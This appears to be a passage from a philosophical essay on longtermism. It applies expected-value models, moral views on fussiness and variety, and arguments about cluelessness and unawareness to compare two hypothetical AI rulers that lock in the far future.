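*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) gives a mathematical model of the value of an intervention that aims to put the world in a state S, such as the survival of civilization. That value depends on how much better S is than the alternative, how much the intervention raises the probability of S, how long S would last, and how long the alternative would have lasted. If the alternative would soon have turned into S anyway, bringing about S achieves little.

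Tarsney represents both kinds of failure to last as "exogenous nullifying events", after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the intervention succeeded. If S is the survival of civilization, a later catastrophe could destroy what the intervention saved, or a new intelligent species could replace what would have been lost. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has occurred by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the intervention is

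EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability of S, vₑ is how much better each year on Earth is under S than under the alternative, vₛ is the same yearly difference for each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The integral adds up the benefits until the last stars burn out.

Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million: reducing the risk of human extinction, and funding public health programs that would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. To estimate p cautiously, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the value of spending the $1 million on extinction risk, as a multiple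 of the value of the health programs.

| Nullifying events per year | If civilization settles the stars | If it stays in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

Reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money if the rate of nullifying events, r, is below about 1 in 7,400 per year for a civilization that settles the stars, or about 1 in 83 million per year for one that never leaves the solar system. The results for a spacefaring civilization are very sensitive to r because the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. Adding up a cubic quantity that decays at rate r gives a total proportional to 1/r⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer can make the intervention 10,000 times more valuable.

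This also means unlikely possibilities can dominate the estimate. Suppose civilization has a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, and then there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. That combination alone makes the intervention worth about 47 times as much as the health programs. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but concludes that the argument for prioritizing the far future survives if we are willing to do so.

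The same discount applies to A and B. Suppose the gain of 0.15 from moving a percentage point from B to A would build up evenly over a million years if nothing interrupted it. If events that make the choice of ruler irrelevant occur once in a million years on average, the expected gain is about 0.095. If they occur once in 10,000 years, it is only 0.0015. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, so their r would be higher. A genuine lock-in would be an exception because very little could undo it, and the main uncertainty would then be how much better one ruler is than another.

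### Neutral attractors

A state can last for a very long time without being reliably good or bad. Tarsney called this problem "Neutral Attractors" in an earlier draft, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019). An attractor is a state that a system tends to stay in once it gets there. A large interstellar civilization might be an attractor, while its good institutions might not be. If such civilizations shift unpredictably between good and bad periods, their expected value could be close to zero, and we could have lasting effects on the far future "but not effects that matter".

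The 2022 version raises the same worry without the name and adds a reply. For the expected value to be extremely close to zero, the good and bad possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly, which Tarsney calls "an improbable coincidence". He still thinks the worry deserves investigation.

The reply gives us reason to think that the average isn't exactly zero, but it doesn't establish whether the average is positive or negative. A's average of 20 is 50 points from the good world minus 30 from the bad one. If the good world's probability were 0.4 and the bad one's 0.3, the average would be −5, and neither average requires a coincidence.

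The problem is more serious for the constitution enforcer than for the happiness maximizer, because the constitution leaves more of life free to change. Imagine a society that alternates between good and bad periods, with a 1% chance each century of switching from one to the other. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the society is in a good period about half the time. Starting in a good period rather than a bad one adds only about 50 good centuries.

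Suppose a different constitution doubles the chance of recovering from a bad period to 2% per century. In the long run, the society is in a good period two-thirds of the time, which adds about 1,700 good centuries. A forecaster can compare the two constitutions without predicting when the bad periods will come, but needs evidence that one constitution helps people recover faster. Knowing that an AI will enforce it forever isn't evidence of that.

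The effects of an early improvement can last through some kinds of random change. Tarsney also imagines that the quality of a society's moral values moves up or down one step at a time, with equal probability. If someone raises it by one step, its expected level is one step higher at every later time, even though the actual level keeps changing.

### Fussy and easygoing views

The averages also depend on how much of a future's potential value is lost when something about it isn't ideal. Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future is worth at least half as much. On a fussy view, even if humanity survives, we are very unlikely to reach a mostly-great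 future (with a chance below about 1%, for example) if people make no more effort to promote the best outcomes than they do today.

Forethought tests such views on "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives. On an easygoing view, this future is at least mostly great. But if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, with no upper limit, even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within our reach. Using all of them wouldn't guarantee a mostly great future either, because the best uses of matter and energy may be far more valuable than most others.

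A view that sets an upper limit on value isn't necessarily easygoing. Suppose a view limits the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, in the same way, and counts common-sense utopia around one star as more than halfway to the upper limit. Then imagine a civilization that spans all 10²² reachable stars and is wonderful at all but one. The bad things at that one star would also take the civilization more than halfway to the limit on badness, so it would lose more than half of its potential value.

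Forethought does find an easygoing view, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit and measures only the difference that humanity makes to the universe. But on this view, a tiny change in the balance of good and bad across millions of galaxies could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy. Fussy views are also hard to accept, since someone who holds one should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful to us.

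The choice of view can change which option has the higher average value. In one of Forethought's examples, a cautious option offers a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table shows the averages calculated from Forethought's figures, treating the near-best future as worth 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future.

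| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious average | Ambitious average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If two possible rulers offered these prospects, forecasters who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which ruler was better. Someone unsure which view is right could weight all three equally, which gives an average of about 0.53 for the cautious option and −333 for the ambitious one. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally under all three views. Under another method that Forethought considers, the two options come out nearly equal, and under a third the ambitious one is far better.

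The expected value of the future can be high even if few possible futures are near-best. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people design them to fly. An optimizer also designs its world, so a forecaster who counts few futures as near-best can still expect one from an optimizer that shares their values.

Fussy views tend to increase the difference in value between the worlds that different rulers would produce. Suppose a ruler who shares our values would achieve 0.9 of the best feasible value. By a fussy standard, other rulers might achieve 0.001, so moving one percentage point of probability from them to the ruler who shares our values raises expected value by about 0.009. By an easygoing standard, the others might achieve 0.7, and the same shift raises it by only 0.002.

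A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only 0.00001 of the best feasible one on this scale might still be much better than the present world, and need not be barren or neutral.

### Value as a product

A single flaw might ruin a future, partly because the future's value could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Forethought illustrates this with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because of the 0.03.

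In the general version of the model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the expected value of the future is 1/2^N. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is then worth about 0.48, one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and more than half are worth less than 0.01.

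A forecaster can use the model to see how much it helps to know an optimizer's values. If the values guarantee that two of the five factors will be perfect, the expected value rises from 1/32 to 1/8. If they guarantee that one factor will be zero, the whole future is worth nothing, however well the others turn out. This makes it especially damaging to leave a factor out of the optimizer's values, since an optimizer tends to push whatever it doesn't value to a minimum. If the future's value were instead the average of the five factors, losing one completely would lower the expected value only from 0.5 to 0.4.

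The expected value depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same score, the expected value of the product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Some things that make a future good may help to produce others. For example, a free society may be better at discovering what makes people happy. A single optimizer might also make all five scores high or all five low, because the same values would determine them all. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below zero.

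### Futures worse than extinction

Many estimates of the future's value leave out such futures. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it does, can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

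This calculation assigns a value of roughly zero to both human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI. That is reasonable for extinction if nothing replaces us. But an AI that took over would probably build its own civilization. It might fill the galaxy with happy minds or suffering minds, or leave it with none, so valuing that civilization at zero is already a judgment about V(w\*).

MacAskill says that his series of essays focuses on making good futures better rather than avoiding futures of negative value, though he thinks we should take those seriously too. An average of 0.1 doesn't show how likely they are. It could come from a 30% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and a 50% chance of one worth nothing. Preventing the bad futures would triple the average. If the worst future is worth −10,000, as it is on one of Forethought's views, a one-in-100,000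 chance of it would cancel an average of 0.1.

How much weight to give suffering is uncertain. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. Suppose A's bad world contains only suffering, and its value of −150 counts suffering and happiness equally. If suffering instead counts four times as much, that world is worth −600, and A's average falls from +20 to −70. B is then a much better ruler than A, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

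### The value of variety

Most theories for comparing populations imply that the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as possible. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He compares a world of extraordinarily diverse people who all live very good lives with an equally large world made up of exact copies of the first world's best-off person. He thinks the diverse world is better, even though the copies are slightly happier on average.

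Two common principles imply the opposite. The first is that raising some people's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes a world better. The second is that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters. Raising everyone in the diverse world to the level of its happiest person produces a better world by the first principle. This improved world has exactly as many people at each level as the world of copies, so the two are equally good by the second principle. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original diverse world. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by giving up the second principle.

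His alternative, which he calls saturationism, arranges all possible kinds of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up a small area around it. Each further experience of nearly the same kind adds less light, and no area can exceed a fixed brightness. Unhappy experiences do the same separately, and the value of the world is the total light from happy experiences minus the total from unhappy ones.

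A made-up example shows how much this could change an estimate. Suppose n copies of one kind of happy experience are worth n/(n + 1,000), so that no kind can be worth more than 1, and ignore any overlap between kinds. A trillion copies of a single experience are then worth almost exactly 1, while a trillion experiences divided equally among a million kinds are worth about 999,000. If every experience is equally happy, the happiness maximizer is indifferent between these worlds, and it would choose the single kind if producing it took even slightly fewer resources.

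On this view, the naive forecaster who expected the happiness maximizer to create a diverse and thriving society would have greatly overestimated the future's worth. A forecaster who accepted the view would need to know how varied the experiences an optimizer created would be, but not which experiences they would be. The constitution enforcer might do better if its constitution let people live in many different ways, although a small civilization could produce only a small fraction of the possible experiences.

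MacAskill concedes that some of saturationism's implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". By default, it treats happiness and suffering symmetrically, so a trillion copies of one terrible experience would be hardly worse than a few million. If A's bad world repeated the same suffering endlessly, saturationism could therefore make A look much safer than most people would consider it.

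The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that if a theorist draws the map of possible experiences and sets the measurements to fit their own intuitions, the calculation will give the results they want. MacAskill largely grants the premise. He says he chose some of saturationism's structure because it avoids conclusions he finds unacceptable, and he doesn't claim that distances on the map correspond to anything independent of the theory. Forecasters who already value variety can use saturationism to work out what that implies, but a high score for a varied future isn't evidence that variety is valuable.

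## When the possible outcomes cannot be listed

An expected value is an average over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Even when an optimizer's values are known, nobody can list the worlds it might produce or assign them probabilities with much confidence. The optimizer may find options that no forecaster has thought of. If one person gives the happiness maximizer a 20% chance of producing something terrible and another says 40%, neither may have any evidence against the other's estimate.

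### Risk, imprecision and unawareness

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, meaning she knows every possible outcome and its probability. If she instead draws from an urn of 100 red and black balls, knowing only that between 30 and 60 are red, she still knows the possible outcomes, but her information doesn't determine the probability of drawing red. Some philosophers would use imprecise probability here, representing her beliefs with a set of probability functions whose values for red cover the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6.

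If a bet costs $2 and pays $10 on red, her expected gain is between $1 and $4, so she should take it. If the bet costs $5, her expected gain is between −$2 and $1. Under the maximality rule, she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set, so here she has no preference. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a 10-cent discount would persuade her to bet, but it only moves her range to between −$1.90 and $1.10, so she still has no preference. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and obscure, this rule seems to conflict with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning).

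Unawareness is a further problem. Suppose the urn may also contain objects the gambler has never seen, with unannounced prizes. She can add "something else" to her list, but she has little idea what it is worth. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

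Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) disagrees because under unawareness, unlike ordinary uncertainty, we can't specify the outcomes we are weighing.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016 Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about the effects of an action. Helping someone across a road delays a few cars, which may change when some couples conceive and therefore which children exist. One of those children might become a tyrant and another might prevent a tyranny, but we have exactly as much reason to expect one as the other. In cases like this, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, the possibilities cancel out. MacAskill gives this answer to worries about what he calls "weird butterfly effects".

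Complex cluelessness arises when the reasons on each side are different in kind. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a population, with effects on its economy, politics and environment that could be good or bad. Each effect has its own evidence, so we can't assume by symmetry that they balance. The choice between the two rulers also involves reasons that differ in kind. The happiness maximizer might create vastly more happy lives than the constitution enforcer, but it might also eliminate everything else that makes a life worth living.

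DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the outcomes we haven't thought of cancel out, because any such symmetry breaks as soon as we discover something new. Suppose a forecaster who made this assumption learns of an unexpected way for the maximizer's future to go wrong. The discovery could mean that many more dangers remain undiscovered, or, if people look hardest for dangers, that most of what remains undiscovered is good. In a comment on the post, Robi Rahman objected that a forecaster with such information should update and act on the new estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and its net effect is unclear. He seems right that we have no grounds for assuming exact cancellation, but it doesn't follow that the remaining imbalance is large enough to reverse a decision.

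### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni first set out his full argument in a series of essays in 2025. It concerns impartial altruists, who give weight to the consequences of their actions for everyone, everywhere and at all times. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
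2. We can conceive of the consequences only through coarse descriptions, such as "a world run by these values". Each covers a huge number of worlds that differ greatly in value, and a catch-all covers whatever our descriptions leave out.
3. We can imagine more specific versions of each description and assign them values, but our evidence doesn't determine how likely each version is. Many probability functions are therefore reasonable, and each gives a different expected value.
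4. If A does better on some of these functions and B does better on others, the two are incomparable. Averaging the functions wouldn't help, because we would need weights for them, and any precise weights would be as arbitrary as a precise probability.
5. For any two actions open to us now, the reasonable functions probably do disagree. Impartial altruism then gives us no reason to prefer either action.

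The last step depends on how widely the functions disagree. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think they disagree a great deal. First, the possibilities we have thought of are not a fair sample, because they reflect what interests us, whom we talk to and what our community happened to discuss first. Second, dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve this. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains good and bad worlds in unknown proportions.

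His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He considers four long-term outcomes: lock-in by a rogue AI, by benevolent humans or by malevolent humans, and everything else. In one estimate, the research lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of benevolent humans by 1 point, malevolent humans by 0.1 and other outcomes by 0.9. If the four are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the net effect is

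−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If a future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, perhaps because humans turn out to be philosophically stubborn, the result is −0.0122. The table shows this and two other pairs of estimates, each from a different starting point.

| What changes | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
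| The research raises the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.5, at the expense of other outcomes | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The chance of benevolent humans rises by 0.04 points instead of 0.2, and other outcomes gain the difference | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

He describes the underlying ranges as wild guesses and chose the pairs to show how the sign can change. The example therefore only shows what follows if ranges this wide are reasonable. Greaves and MacAskill don't expect any plausible degree of imprecision to undermine the case for work on AI risk. Someone could also reject the first negative result if they were sure that benevolent humans would do better than a rogue AI.

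But knowing the order of the outcomes isn't always enough. Suppose an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If these futures are worth 0.5, 0.9 and −0.5 respectively, the intervention raises expected value by 0.03. If the future with benevolent humans is worth only 0.52, the order stays the same, but the intervention lowers expected value by 0.008.

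### An interval comparison of two rulers

The same method can compare control by the happiness maximizer with control by the constitution enforcer. The intervals below are invented. They use the scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| Case | Maximizer | Enforcer | Maximizer's advantage | Is the order settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.85 | Yes |
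| Overlapping intervals | −0.2 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.85 | No |
| Overlap with a shared cause | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.27 | Yes |

In the first case, the maximizer is better even on the least favorable estimate. Moving one percentage point of probability from the enforcer to the maximizer gains between 0.001 and 0.0085, so the forecaster knows that the change helps but not by how much.

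In the second case, neither ruler is better than the other. The enforcer is better than extinction on every estimate and the maximizer isn't, but that gives the forecaster no reason to choose the enforcer, because an option that is certain to beat doing nothing can still be incomparable with a riskier one.

The third case shows why it isn't enough to check whether two intervals overlap. Suppose both rulers would fill their worlds with digital minds, and the forecaster puts the probability that such minds feel anything, q, between 0.1 and 0.9. If the maximizer's world is worth 0.8q and the enforcer's 0.5q, the maximizer's world is worth 0.3q more whatever q is. The intervals overlap only because both depend on the same unknown.

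Unlisted worlds can widen the intervals until the order disappears. Let u be the probability that the optimizer creates a world the forecaster hasn't listed, L the average value of the listed worlds, and X the average value of the unlisted ones. Then

E[V | v] = (1 − u) × L + u × X

Suppose the expected value of the listed worlds, L, is 0.6 for the maximizer and 0.2 for the enforcer. The probability of an unlisted world, u, is the same for both, and the value of the unlisted worlds, X, could be anything from −1 to 1 for either. The maximizer is better for all possible values of X only if 0.4 × (1 − u) is greater than 2u, so u must be less than about 17%. If unlisted worlds could be as bad as −10, u must be less than 3.5%. It is hard to see what evidence could show that u is 3% rather than 30%.

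Knowing the optimizer's values can help because they apply to unlisted worlds too. Any world the maximizer creates will contain at least as much happiness as the best plan we can describe would produce. Suppose a forecaster cares enough about happiness to conclude that any such world is worth at least 0.3. X is then between 0.3 and 1 for the maximizer and still between −1 and 1 for the enforcer, which is enough to rank the two as long as u is below about 36%. Similarly, a constitution that clearly forbids torture could reassure someone who favors the enforcer, because it would exclude some of the worst worlds.

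If the forecaster's own standard is total happiness, u doesn't matter, because the enforcer can't do better by that standard than a competent maximizer with the same feasible set. Unawareness is therefore most damaging when U and V differ and the values don't usefully limit how bad an unlisted world could be.

### Acting on a best guess

Some critics say we always have a best guess and should use it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagines someone who must pick a precise answer or die: "When the gun is pressed against your temple, you cash out your credences." DiGiovanni accepts that we always have to choose something, but denies that the need to choose gives us an impartial reason for choosing one option over another. We could pick at random, or for some other reason. This seems right, but it offers little help to someone who has to decide which AI will rule.

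Others say that precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni objects that we can't say which decisions are better on average until we have decided how likely different problems are. Another standard argument is that someone with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. They might swap A for B because they don't prefer either, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. This argument assumes they must judge the second swap without regard to the first. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his own premises, since someone who remembers having had A can refuse the second swap.

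A more modest version of the reply requires only that our intuitions be slightly better than chance. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions, so their hunches about the far future may also reflect factors they can't list, although nobody has checked a forecast about a civilization a million years after lock-in. DiGiovanni grants that their record is weak evidence for this but says it is unclear how to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities occur to us.

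DiGiovanni also has to explain why unawareness doesn't stop us from acting in daily life. We can't list everything that might happen if we eat a sandwich, yet we eat it. He answers that we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have eaten many sandwiches without disaster, so no reasonable way of filling in the details would change the decision. This difference in track record is real, even if we can't measure how much we are unaware of in either case. The critics are right that predictability is a matter of degree, and DiGiovanni agrees. They disagree about whether the far future is so unpredictable that the sign of our estimates depends on arbitrary choices. The case of the forecaster who cares only about happiness shows that no general argument settles this for every pair of actions.

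### Doubts about requiring unanimity

The maximality rule lets a single probability function block a preference. In the earlier case, the maximizer's world is worth 0.8q and q is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the enforcer keeps a biological population worth exactly 0.1, the maximizer is better whenever q is above 0.125. That is almost the whole range, but maximality still gives no preference because the enforcer is better when q is below 0.125. If the forecaster had set the lower limit at 0.13 instead of 0.1, maximality would have preferred the maximizer.

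In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) argues that a preference can instead be justified to a greater or lesser degree. One measure he suggests is the difference between the two intervals' midpoints divided by the sum of their half-widths. Here the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.1 and the half-widths are 0.32 and 0, so the score is about 0.94 in favor of the maximizer.

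Jesse Clifton pointed out in response that comparing midpoints can reverse a ranking when we include people whom neither option affects. Suppose there are four reasonable probability functions. The maximizer's expected values on them are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the enforcer's are 0, 0, 0 and −2, so the midpoints are 0 and −1 and the maximizer is ahead. If we also count the inhabitants of a distant galaxy whom neither ruler can affect, with expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the totals become 0, −2, 0 and 0 for the maximizer and −1, −1, 1 and −1 for the enforcer. The midpoints are now −1 and 0, so the enforcer is ahead. The figures are Vinding's, though he doesn't apply them to rulers. He accepts the reversal as a possible drawback but thinks that maximality's implications are worse. The reversal seems a serious flaw when choosing between rulers, since the galaxy will be the same whichever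 of them wins.

Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself were judges in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The judges awarded several prizes but not the largest, worth up to $50,000, because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since one judge had written it and another had defended a related one.

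Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that we can rule out some options even under maximality. Suppose the maximizer's future is worth 1 if some hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and the enforcer's is worth the reverse. A third ruler's future is worth 0.4 either way. Reasonable probability functions give the hypothesis a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so no ruler has a higher expected value than another on all of them. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 0.5 on every function, which beats the third ruler's 0.4. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable function.

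Clifton objects that an option can meet that standard and still be terrible on other functions. Here both the maximizer and the enforcer meet it, though each might be worth as little as 0.1. The coin toss is also odd because, once the coin has landed, the forecaster no longer prefers the winner to the third ruler. Thornley's argument weakens DiGiovanni's claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, but it doesn't determine which of the two remaining rulers to choose.

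### Leaving the unknown out

Another response is to set aside the consequences we can't assess. Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) proposes preferring simple, robust arguments to elaborate ones. An argument with ten steps can go wrong in more places than an argument with one. In earlier essays, DiGiovanni answers a version of this idea by arguing that each complicated effect may be unlikely, but there are so many that together they could outweigh the simple ones.

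Bracketing is a theory that makes the idea of setting consequences aside more precise. An entrant writing as Impartial Partially defended a version based on individual people, under which one act is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring anyone for whom we can't tell which act is better. Aldred and Tremlett report that Mogensen praised the essay but thought the result might depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet. That difficulty is severe for a choice between rulers, because almost nobody who would live under the maximizer would also exist under the enforcer. DiGiovanni doubts that the most defensible versions of bracketing would guide action, because even a donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

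When impartial reasons don't favor any option, other moral reasons can still settle what a person should do. DiGiovanni stresses that his conclusion does not affect honesty, compassion and other commitments. Someone who can't say which ruler would produce the better universe could still refuse to deceive the public to install one, or object to giving anyone permanent power over people who never agreed to it. But these reasons provide no estimate of how good the future would be.

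### Revisable values and delay

If we can't compare the rulers now, it seems sensible to keep their values open to revision, so that people who know more can correct our mistakes. Suppose one of two possible constitutions will turn out to be worth 1 and the other 0, and the probability that the first is the good one is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Locking in either has an expected value between 0.1 and 0.9. If a later generation would choose correctly 95% of the time, leaving the choice to them has an expected value of 0.95, which is higher than locking in either constitution now, whatever the probability is within that range.

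The calculation depends on the later generation's reliability, which must include the chance that it still has the power to choose. If that figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95, the ranking is uncertain again. An amendment clause that allows citizens to fix a bad law also allows a faction to rewrite the constitution and then remove the clause. The policy also makes the future harder to predict, though a forecaster might reasonably expect better outcomes from a society that can change its values than from one that can't.

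Vinding thinks unawareness counts in favor of such policies, because much of the value of building up knowledge and resources comes from being able to act on considerations we haven't yet discovered. DiGiovanni replies that any concrete attempt to do this will have side effects, including on which values get locked in, that may matter more than the intended benefit. Vinding agrees that the side effects may be large, but says they only weaken the justification for a comparison. A forecaster can rank leaving values open above fixing them now without a view about every world that might follow, but needs one about who will hold power and how well they will reason. That is still demanding, but we have at least some evidence about how institutions correct their errors.

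Pausing AI development raises the same issue over a shorter period. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, someone tries to judge whether a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A pause could give safety research and governments time to catch up. It could also come too early to be useful, or restrain only careful developers while reckless ones advance. If the person can't weigh these considerations, learning that a letter in favor of a pause has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000 won't settle whether a pause would help. A research program that answers only the easy questions might fail in the same way.

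Information gathered during a delay is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 entry in the competition, uses simulations to compare an agent that acts on precise probabilities with one that keeps them imprecise. In a published reply, DiGiovanni reads one of its models as showing that an agent can do better by exploring first and acting on what it learns than by keeping to familiar choices. He grants that this is true for some time horizons, but we don't know how much time we have, and exploration can do harm. For anyone studying a future ruler, the time available ends at lock-in. A ten-year delay would be valuable if the main uncertainties took five years to resolve, but might achieve little if they took a thousand.

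Some research could improve forecasts without settling any of these questions. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often new considerations have overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more frequent. The results would give forecasters some evidence about how wide their intervals should be, although none of those fields would include a civilization that an optimizer had controlled for a million years.
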